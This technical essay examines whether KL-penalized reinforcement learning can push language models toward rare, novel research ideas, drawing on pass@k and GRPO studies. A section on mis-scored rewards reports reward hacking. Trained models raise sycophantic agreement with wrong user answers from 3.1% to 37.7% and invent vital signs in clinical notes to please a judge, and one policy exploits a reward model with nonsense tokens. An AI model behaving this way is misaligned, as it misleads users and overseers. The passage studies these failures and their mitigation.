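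Universal priors have serious drawbacks. No computer can calculate one exactly, because that requires knowing what every possible program eventually does. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, though changing the language shifts them by at most a fixed number of bits. Hypotheses that no program can express still get zero probability. And Gelman and Shalizi argue that a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be too messy for anyone to work with or interpret. Even so, a reasoner with a universal prior can in principle avoid the problem of new theories, as long as it has a language that can express every theory.

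### What a language model can already write

A language model has such a language. Its output space, the set of texts it could be asked to assign a probability to, contains every sequence of tokens up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,410 sequences of 300 tokens. They include every 300-token research proposal that can be written in that vocabulary, even one with newly coined terms, because the model can spell those from smaller tokens. Unlike the inspector's space, which left out contaminated strips, the model's space includes every idea that can be written within the maximum length. If a model never proposes such an idea, it is because the model assigns it either zero probability or a tiny one.

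The model hasn't necessarily conceived of all these ideas. People in Newton's day had an alphabet that could spell out general relativity, but none of them had thought of it. A language model also assigns probability differently from a universal prior. The universal prior gives less probability to ideas that need longer programs, while the model gives less to text unlike what it learned from. A simple idea that experts never write about can therefore be relatively probable under the universal prior and extremely improbable under the model.

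A catch-all answer wouldn't make the model more inventive. Suppose developers trained a reference policy to answer "something nobody has thought of" 5% of the time. No experimenter could test that answer, so it would never earn a reward for a successful idea. If they instead spread the 5% evenly over all 300-token sequences, each sequence would get a probability of about 10^−1,411, and almost everything the model sampled from that 5% would be gibberish.

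Shimony wrote that his scheme was "in no way 'a logic of discovery'" and only supported whatever ability people have to make intelligent guesses. The inspector's reserve of belief would not have helped her until she thought of the strips. A policy that learns from reward has to make the guess itself and write it out in enough detail that someone can test it.

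## How much reward a rare idea needs

No finite reward can raise an idea from a probability of zero, but a large enough reward can make any other idea almost certain, even one that the reference policy gives one chance in a million. The reward needed depends on β and on how rare the idea is.

### From one in a million to almost certain

Suppose a novel idea has a reference probability of p and earns a reward of 1, while every conventional idea earns 0. The tilt multiplies the novel idea's probability by exp(1/β) and the others' by exp(0), which is 1. Dividing by the total gives the probability that the best policy proposes the novel idea:

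π*(novel) = p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the total for every wording of the idea.

| Reference probability p | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0027 | 0.957 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 | 0.145 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.998 | ≈ 1 | 0.072 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | ≈ 1 | 0.036 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻²² | ≈ 1 | 0.014 |
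| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

At β = 0.1, the best policy proposes the one-in-a-million idea about 2% of the time. Halving β raises that to 99.8%. The change is so abrupt because a reward of 1 adds 1/β to the idea's natural log odds, which start at −13.8. Adding 10 at β = 0.1 brings them to −3.8, and adding 20 at β = 0.05 brings them to 6.2.

The last column gives the β at which the novel idea reaches even odds. If its reward exceeds that of the conventional ideas by Δ, the break-even point is

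Δ = β ln((1 − p)/p)

which for a small p is almost exactly β ln(1/p). A rare idea therefore stays rare only while its reward advantage is small beside β ln(1/p). Because of the logarithm, extreme rarity is easier to overcome than it looks. An idea at 10⁻³⁰ is 27 orders of magnitude less likely than one at 10⁻³, but developers need only lower β tenfold to bring it to even odds.

These formulas depend only on the ratio of reward to β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

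### The KL cost of a rare idea

The penalty gives the same answer in another form. Raising an idea from probability p to probability q, and shrinking all the others in proportion, produces a KL divergence of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million idea to one half produces a divergence of about 6.2 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the reference policy. At the break-even β of 0.072, the penalty is 0.45 and average reward rises by 0.50, so the change is worth making. The divergence is 13.1 nats if the idea starts at 10⁻¹² and 33.8 nats if it starts at 10⁻³⁰.

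A smaller share requires much less divergence from the reference policy. Raising the one-in-a-million idea to 1% multiplies its probability by ten thousand but adds only 0.08 nats, because the divergence averages over everything the new policy writes, and 99% of that is still the kind of thing the reference policy writes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence for a small share α as α ln(α/p), where p is the idea's probability under the reference policy.

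In one real case, an automated search for token sequences that score highly under the reward model Starling 7B-alpha found one whose log probability under the language model Llama 2-chat was about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10⁵⁸². Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be about 1.3, far more than the gain, so the optimal policy would almost never produce this sequence.

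### Two successes with the same reward

In the table, every conventional idea fails. Suppose instead that 10% of the reference policy's conventional proposals work, and that the reward is 1 for any idea that works and 0 otherwise. The novel idea also works, and its reference probability is still one in a million.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β, because the tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Conventional successes therefore stay 100,000 times as probable as the novel one. Lowering β removes the failures, which raises the novel idea's probability from one in a million to at most about one in 100,000. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a novel success never becomes more probable than a conventional one that was more probable under the reference, unless developers change the reward to favour rare successes.

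Real training can eliminate one of two equally rewarded answers, even though the exact optimum would keep the starting model's proportions of them. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with the standard method ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

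*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the same constant ratio for standard reward training and compares it with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given a correct answer and then guides the original token by token. The optimum of self-distillation can widen the gap in probability between two correct answers, because a common answer is more likely to resemble the example the copy was given. In a toy problem with two equally good regions, reward training kept both at every β above zero, while self-distillation collapsed to the region that was slightly more likely under the starting policy.

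A novel idea therefore has to earn a higher reward than a conventional success to overtake it. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 tokens and two groups of good answers. Each common answer has a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, while each rare answer has a reference probability of 0.26% and a reward of 1. The optimum favours the common answers when β is above about 0.132 and the rare ones when it is below. In their experiment, the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts.

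If the reward for a research idea only measures whether the experiment worked, a routine success gets the same score as one that opens a new field. A graded score could be higher for the second. If conventional successes earned 0.9 and the novel idea earned 1, the novel idea would become as likely as the conventional successes at a β of about 0.009.

### When β is a thousandth

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, and a one-in-a-million idea needs a reward advantage of only 0.014 to reach even odds. Even the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would become worth producing, because the penalty for its 13.35 nats would be 0.013, which is less than the gain in reward.

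At this setting, the reference policy has little influence on the optimum where rewards differ. The penalty therefore doesn't force a system trained from expert proposals to stay conventional, except when unconventional ideas have zero probability under the reference or earn only the same reward as conventional ones. Any other limit has to come from outside the formula. The most important candidate is sampling, since a training run can reward only the ideas that the model produces.

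Training also usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always include an explicit KL penalty. The policy still tends to stay close to the reference, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence. This closeness has little to do with β, and a longer run could weaken it.

The path that training takes also matters. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy during training, which in the ideal case is only equivalent to lowering β. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found in experiments that training with these resets gave a significantly higher true reward than training in a single run, at similar scores on the learned reward. The paper describes this result as surprising and attributes it to training dynamics,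 which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

### Rare merit and rare mistakes

A scoring error of 0.014 can overturn odds of a million to one just as a real advantage of 0.014 can, because the tilt depends only on the score. Suppose the reference gives one chance in 100,000 to a worthless proposal that the judge mistakenly scores at 1, the same as the novel success. The worthless proposal starts out ten times as probable as the novel success and stays so at every β. If the judge scored it at 1.1, it would be about 220,000 times as probable at β = 0.01.

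A judge that is usually right can still make this kind of mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | True merit | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so a developer who checked it on ordinary samples would probably be satisfied. Under the reference policy, the average true merit is 0.74. As β falls, the policy first shifts probability from the second output to the first, and average merit rises to about 0.86 when β is near 0.035. As β falls further, the third output becomes more likely. It is as likely as the first at a β of about 0.006, where average merit is 0.65. At 0.001 the policy produces almost nothing else, and average merit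 drops to 0.40.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in an exact calculation with five outputs. True reward starts at 0.31, peaks near 0.67, and falls to 0.40 when β reaches 0.05. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a weaker penalty can even change whether training makes a behaviour more or less common, because a few rare, very highly scored answers begin to dominate the average.

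### Heavy-tailed errors and what followed

Kwa and colleagues studied the most extreme version of this problem in 2024. They treated the learned reward as true quality plus an error and asked how quickly the probability of a high score falls under the reference policy as the score increases. It falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

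For example, suppose the chance of a score above t under the reference policy is exp(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. A new policy copies the reference except that once in 100,000 outputs it produces something that scores a million through an error. Its average reward rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.01 nats. If the chance were exp(−t), the same change would add about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

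They prove that lowering β raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they doubted that real errors are independent of quality. They also noted that a reward with a maximum rules out the catastrophe. Research scores usually have a maximum because they are often pass-or-fail results or marks out of ten. But a low β still ruined the policy in the three-output example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. Later work has therefore paid more attention to ordinary errors among the highest scores.

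Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why those errors matter most. If the scores of the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they assume, the top-scoring tenth of outputs receives 15% of the best policy's probability when β is 1, 63% when it is 0.1, and more than 99.99% when it is 0.01. A judge that misranks the top outputs does little harm while the policy stays near the reference, but performance collapses as the policy moves away. Once the policy has moved a moderate distance, a judge that ranks only the top tenth correctly does almost as well as a perfect one.

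Outputs this good are rare under the reference policy, so there are few to train the judge on. The researchers took examples from stronger models and had another model write grading criteria that separated the excellent answers from the good ones. On health questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 22% to 34%. For research ideas that experts almost never propose, it is unclear where such examples would come from.

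Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured how easily a check on typical outputs misses rare errors. They gave a model quiz questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and let it choose only between that answer and the correct one. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. They then calculated the exact tilt towards a judge that rewards agreement with the user, and the error rate rose to 37.7% at a β of 0.25. In their theoretical model, the break-even formula also gives the point at which such errors take over, with the judge's overestimate in place of the reward advantage.

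They tried to repair the judge by replacing its scores with correct ones on a sample of answers. When the sample came from the original model, 97% of the answers were correct, and after 256 labels the error rate was still above 33%. They then drew the sample from a distribution that gives extra weight to answers the judge might cause the trained model to overproduce. With the same number of labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

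An experiment with actual training gave a similar result. A model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge that rewarded complete notes overrated those with invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented details. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes. After training, the share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes were typical and fell to 1.0% when they came from the new distribution. A language model supplied the labels and the final quality ratings, so physicians might have judged the notes differently.

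### Safeguards that also hold back good ideas

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more severely. The researchers made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. As the policy moved away from the reference, a stronger evaluator's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty. The two penalties differed in the same way when a policy learned to attack a real reward model with nonsense tokens.

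But a rare good idea needs exactly the kind of increase that this penalty punishes. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

ln Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million idea to 1% incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats on this measure, compared with 0.08 under KL. Raising it to one half incurs 12.4 nats, compared with 6.2. The measure that keeps out rare mistakes therefore also penalizes a cautious first step towards a rare discovery more than fifty times as heavily as KL does.

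Developers can also make the reward itself more cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a range of rewards that an output might deserve, with a probability for each, and replaces their average with the pessimistic value

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over that range. The paper uses the same β here as in the KL penalty, for simplicity. Suppose the judge gives a novel idea an even chance of earning 1 or 0. Its average reward is 0.5, but at β = 0.1 its pessimistic reward is only 0.07.

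With the pessimistic value as r, the tilt exp(r/β) multiplies the idea's probability by only about 2, and lowering β further hardly changes that. The factor can't exceed 1 divided by the judge's probability that the idea fails. If conventional ideas are certain to earn 0, a one-in-a-million idea can reach even odds only if the judge puts its chance of failure at one in a million or less, and few judges could honestly be that confident about an idea nobody has tried.

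*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found in experiments that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward did not need a KL penalty, whereas one trained on an ordinary learned reward became much worse when the penalty was removed. With no penalty, a low reference probability no longer counts against an idea in the objective, but the judge's uncertainty does. That uncertainty is likely to be greatest for ideas unlike anything in the judge's training data.

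## Why an idea that is never sampled is never rewarded

The formula for the best policy covers every possible output, but real training can reward only the few outputs it samples from the model. Training may therefore never make an idea more likely if the idea never appears in a sample, even when its reference probability is above zero and it would earn the highest reward.

### One step of training with GRPO

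In GRPO, the program gives the model a problem and samples a group of answers, typically 8 or 16. In the simplest case, an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

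Finally, the program adjusts the network's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

If one answer out of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. Once sampled, a rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one.

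If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) calls this the zero-reward barrier. A KL penalty, if used, still acts on a failed group, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference.

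### How long a rare success takes to appear

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem on each pass, or 160 in total. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a group of eight and across all 160 attempts, assuming p stays constant.

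| Success rate p | Chance in 8 attempts | Chance in 160 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | ≈ 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 80% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 15% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 0.016% | 3 million |

If an idea has a small probability p of being sampled on each attempt, a 95% chance of sampling it at least once takes about 3/p attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At a β of 0.001, the exact optimal policy would almost always propose a one-in-a-million idea that earns 1 when everything else earns 0. But a run with 160 attempts has only about one chance in 6,000 of sampling that idea and rewarding it.

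The same arithmetic limits what a series of failures can prove. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate that 8,192 failures in a row put a 95% upper bound of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ on the success rate, or roughly 1 in 2,700. Those failures are consistent with a true rate of one in 10,000, one in a million or zero.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers use it to find out whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the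 starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The starting model also solves nearly every problem that the trained model solves. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a starting model solved 23 problems and the trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the starting model had solved.

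They ran six training algorithms without a KL penalty, following DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty so that the model can move further from its starting point. The exact optimum then no longer depends on the reference, but the samples still come from the model, which begins as a copy of the reference, so removing the penalty doesn't supply the missing samples. On held-out problems, the starting model had a pass@256 of 69.1%, and the six trained versions had between 67.0% and 69.7%. Adding back a small penalty (β = 0.001) left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so the penalty can narrow the range of problems a model solves.

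Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the vast number of possible texts. A program that learns Go by playing against itself always gets a signal, because one side wins every game. A language model that strays from its usual way of writing mostly produces nonsense, which gets no reward, so what it samples depends on how it wrote before reward training. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its starting version at every number of attempts tested. Training on a written solution raises the probability of that text whether or not the model would ever have sampled it.

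### 48 questions gained and 175 lost

Prolonged training might give rare successes time to appear. Liu and colleagues (2025) claimed this for *ProRL*, which trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long, using GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference policy. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL's results on letter-shape puzzles as the main evidence that training can go beyond the starting model.

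Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, checked the claim question by question. They gave each trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts and recorded whether each produced at least one answer that passed the checker. They call the set of questions for which a model produced such an answer its empirical support. For models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each mathematics question got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts. Each puzzle from a collection called Reasoning Gym got between 1,024 and 16,384, and each question in other subjects, including factual questions, science and programming, got 1,024 or 2,048. In the two comparisons at the bottom of the table, OLMo got only 256 attempts per question, and OVR was tested on mathematics questions with pictures.

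| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
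| OVR 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some turnover is inevitable, because a question with a success rate near 1 in 8,192 can be solved in one set of attempts and missed in the next. But the second version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175, which would almost never happen if gains and losses were equally likely. The differences for Phi-4, OLMo and OVR are small enough to be due to chance.

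Thirty-nine of ProRL's 48 gains were outside mathematics. Separate results on Reasoning Gym show how much such gains can depend on the number of attempts. On a puzzle about colouring a 20-vertex graph, the starting model solved 0% of problems in one attempt and the trained model solved 88%. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solved 90%. Anyone who tested it with only one or two attempts would have concluded that training had created the ability from nothing.

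On a planning puzzle called boxnet, the trained model was still ahead at the end of the test, solving 49% of the problems in 16,384 attempts, against 34% for the starting model. Even here, the trained model may only be more efficient. The starting model needed 1,024 attempts to solve a quarter of the problems, while the trained model needed 32. To solve 34%, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts and the trained model 512, which is again a ratio of 32. If that ratio held, the starting model would reach 49% at about half a million attempts, but nobody has run that test.

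With a strict checker, some of what looks like a new ability could just be better formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and usually wrote its answers the way the checker expected, but the starting model often wrote fractions in a different notation or left out the spaces between digits. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant.

### Why training loses old solutions

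The losses are harder to explain than the gains, because the exact tilt would never cause them. With a pass-or-fail reward, it never makes a correct answer less probable, so expected pass@k can't fall for any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. Yet on a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL training raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts.

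Chen and colleagues blame training that continues after a problem is effectively solved. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's probability on the solutions it samples most. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 training passes raised single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

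Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it during training. After 30 steps it had gained 13 olympiad questions and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

They also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. They applied both methods to the same seven-billion-parameter model, using the same dataset, and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks with 256 attempts per question. Supervised fine-tuning matched or improved on the starting model's coverage on all six, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

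DAPO still did better on Minerva with one attempt per question, solving 41% against 36% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, DAPO solved 55% and supervised fine-tuning solved 67%. Someone who wants one reliable answer might prefer DAPO, but someone who can make many attempts to find an unusual answer would prefer the fine-tuned model. However, supervised fine-tuning needs solutions to copy, which nobody can supply for a discovery that hasn't been made.

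### Tasks the starting model never solved

Some experiments test GRPO on tasks where it should learn nothing. Prakash and Buvanesh used a map with ten branches of ten points each, all meeting at the centre. The model reads a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never found a correct path during training, so it received no reward and did not improve.

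They then tried three methods meant for such cases. The first scores each step of an answer by letting the model continue from that step several times and counting the successes. Since every continuation failed, every step got the same score. The second uses a more capable model for the continuations. The steps then got different scores, but the trained model often degenerated into repeating characters or words. The third encourages varied answers, and it also failed.

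Adding easier problems to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm. When half the maps had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve these and then the large maps. Maps with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Paths of only two points didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which problems would teach a useful skill.

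Sun and colleagues overcame the barrier with partial credit. They adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with an invented language, so that no model could have seen solutions to it. On one family of these problems, a model with four billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts at each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first but soon stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

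At that point they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family. Each step sampled 768 programs, or about 345,000 over the 450 steps. Even a success rate of one in 20,000 would produce about 17 complete solutions in that many samples. Training could build on those, so the partial credit only had to make success common enough to appear.

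This reward worked where step-by-step scoring had failed on the maps because it doesn't depend on any attempt succeeding completely. A program that passes three tests out of ten beats one that passes two, even if nobody has written one that passes all ten. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model with 1.7 billion parameters that produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed, but a denser reward raised the rate to nearly 50%. At 0.5%, a group of eight attempts would contain a success about 4% of the time, so successes were rare but could still be sampled.

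A model can also learn from failures, depending on the algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the signal when every answer fails. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting an average, so a group of eight failures makes those eight answers less probable and other answers more probable. If wrong answers drop from 90% to 80% and all other answers grow in proportion, the probability of each of the others doubles, including that of an idea at one in a million that the model has never sampled.

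Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method solved 19 of 30 competition problems in 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the starting model and 14 after GRPO. The gain over the starting model was only three problems there and at most 0.4 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. Making failed answers less probable also makes everything else more probable, including nonsense. Prakash and Buvanesh blame strong negative updates for the repeated characters they saw with the method that encourages variety.

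### How rewarding one answer changes another

The exact tilt treats each input separately and weights each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on that output's reward. A network can't do this, because it uses the same parameters for all inputs and outputs. When training changes the parameters to make one answer more probable, it also changes the probabilities of answers that were never sampled.

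For a small training step on an answer y, the effect on another answer y′ is approximately

change in log π(y′) ≈ η × A(y) × [∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(y′)]

where η is the step size, A(y) is the advantage of y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The term in brackets measures how far the same changes to the parameters would raise both probabilities. If it is positive, rewarding y makes y′ more likely too. If it is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely, which is one way a model can forget solutions it used to find.

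A model that proposes chemistry experiments might choose an unusual catalyst once in 1,000 proposals and, independently, an unusual solvent once in 1,000, so it would combine the two once in a million. Suppose one training problem rewards the catalyst and another rewards the solvent. About 3,000 samples on each problem give a 95% chance of finding the rewarded choice, whereas the same chance of finding the combination directly would take about three million. If training raises the probability of each choice to one half on every problem, the model will propose the combination a quarter of the time on a third problem that needs both. An exact tilt on the first two problems would have left the probability of the combination on the third at one in a million.

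In a real example, Prakash and Buvanesh trained one model only on maps with five branches of five points, and it solved about 65% of the maps with ten branches of ten. They suggest that it had learned reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back to the centre. If so, the model has to search among a few skills instead of all possible sequences of tokens.

Making each step more reliable can greatly improve success on long tasks. If a task takes N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ. For a 20-step task, raising p from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success from about one in a million to about 12%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) finds that success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and that the reliability of the separate steps strongly predicts success on the combined task. The paper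 argues that training can create a new ability by making steps more reliable, without adding new knowledge.

The KL penalty does little to stop this kind of growth. The training program estimates the penalty from samples, so an idea that never appears adds nothing to the estimate, even while its probability is rising. Suppose an idea first appears after its probability has grown from one in a million to 1%. The natural logarithm of that 10,000-fold increase is 9.2, so at a β of 0.001 the penalty on that sample is about 0.009, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1.

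Sharing parameters helps only when the rewarded problems teach something that the new problem needs. A theoretical analysis, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), shows that a model can get stuck if it starts with too low a probability of choosing the right step. A flawed method that sometimes reaches the correct answer still earns rewards, and training can reinforce it until the better method disappears. In research, a conventional approach that sometimes works could displace a better one in the same way.

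Sun and colleagues tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained on separate skills, such as handling a rotating box and a rotating object, made solid gains on problems that combined them. They did much worse on problems the researchers call transformative, which need a different kind of solution. One example is a ball whose starting position makes it repeat the same path forever. These results are encouraging for novel research moves that combine known methods. A move that abandons an assumption behind all the known methods looks more like the transformative problems.

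### Small models and finite samples

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Larger models may have more skills to combine, and may start out giving higher probabilities to useful but unusual answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the narrowing depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training. So the studies disagree partly about which conditions are typical.

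Most of the tasks were also mathematics, programming or puzzles, where a program can check the result. Even there, many checkers look only at the final answer, so with thousands of attempts, a few lucky guesses can make a question count as solved. This probably inflates the starting models' scores, because they depend more on rare successes.

The way researchers sample has the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both drew each token from only the most probable ones, whose probabilities add up to about 95%. A solution that needs any other token can't appear in any number of attempts, even if the model gives it some probability.

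*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "capability expansion", reserving the term for problems that the starting model can't solve with any number of attempts. No finite experiment can confirm that a problem is unsolvable in this sense. A model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve every problem, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. In training, it matters more whether a success appears within the number of attempts that can be run.

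Laboratories can test few research ideas because each test may take weeks, whereas a computer can check thousands of answers to a mathematics problem. If a laboratory can test 1,000 proposals on a question, an idea has a 95% chance of being among them only if the model proposes it, on average, at least once in about 330 attempts. A judge model could score many more proposals at little cost, but it could reward the wrong ones.

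## How much probability an expert-derived policy gives to unusual ideas

A language model almost never assigns a text a probability of exactly zero. The argument about expert references assumes that a model trained on experts' work assigns no probability to novel research moves, or too little to matter. The probability of an unusual idea depends largely on how many unusual choices it needs and whether those choices follow from one another.

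### Where exact zeros come from

At each step of writing, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the score of token w, its probability is

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token gets some probability, and so does every text. A token that scores 13.8 below the leading one is a million times less likely, and a token that scores 46 below is about 10²⁰ times less likely, but neither is impossible.

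Programmers can create a zero on purpose by setting a score to minus infinity, as they do for illegal moves in a game. Cromwell's rule allows these zeros because the rules of the game make such moves impossible. The zeros that affect research ideas usually come from the way programs sample tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

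Suppose a model writing a chemistry proposal is about to name the catalyst. It gives palladium 60%, nickel 25%, copper 11%, iron 3% and everything else 1%. With p at 0.95, the program keeps palladium, nickel and copper, which add up to 96%. Iron drops from 3% to zero, so the model never names it at that point in the text, though without this sampler it would have named iron about once in 33 attempts.

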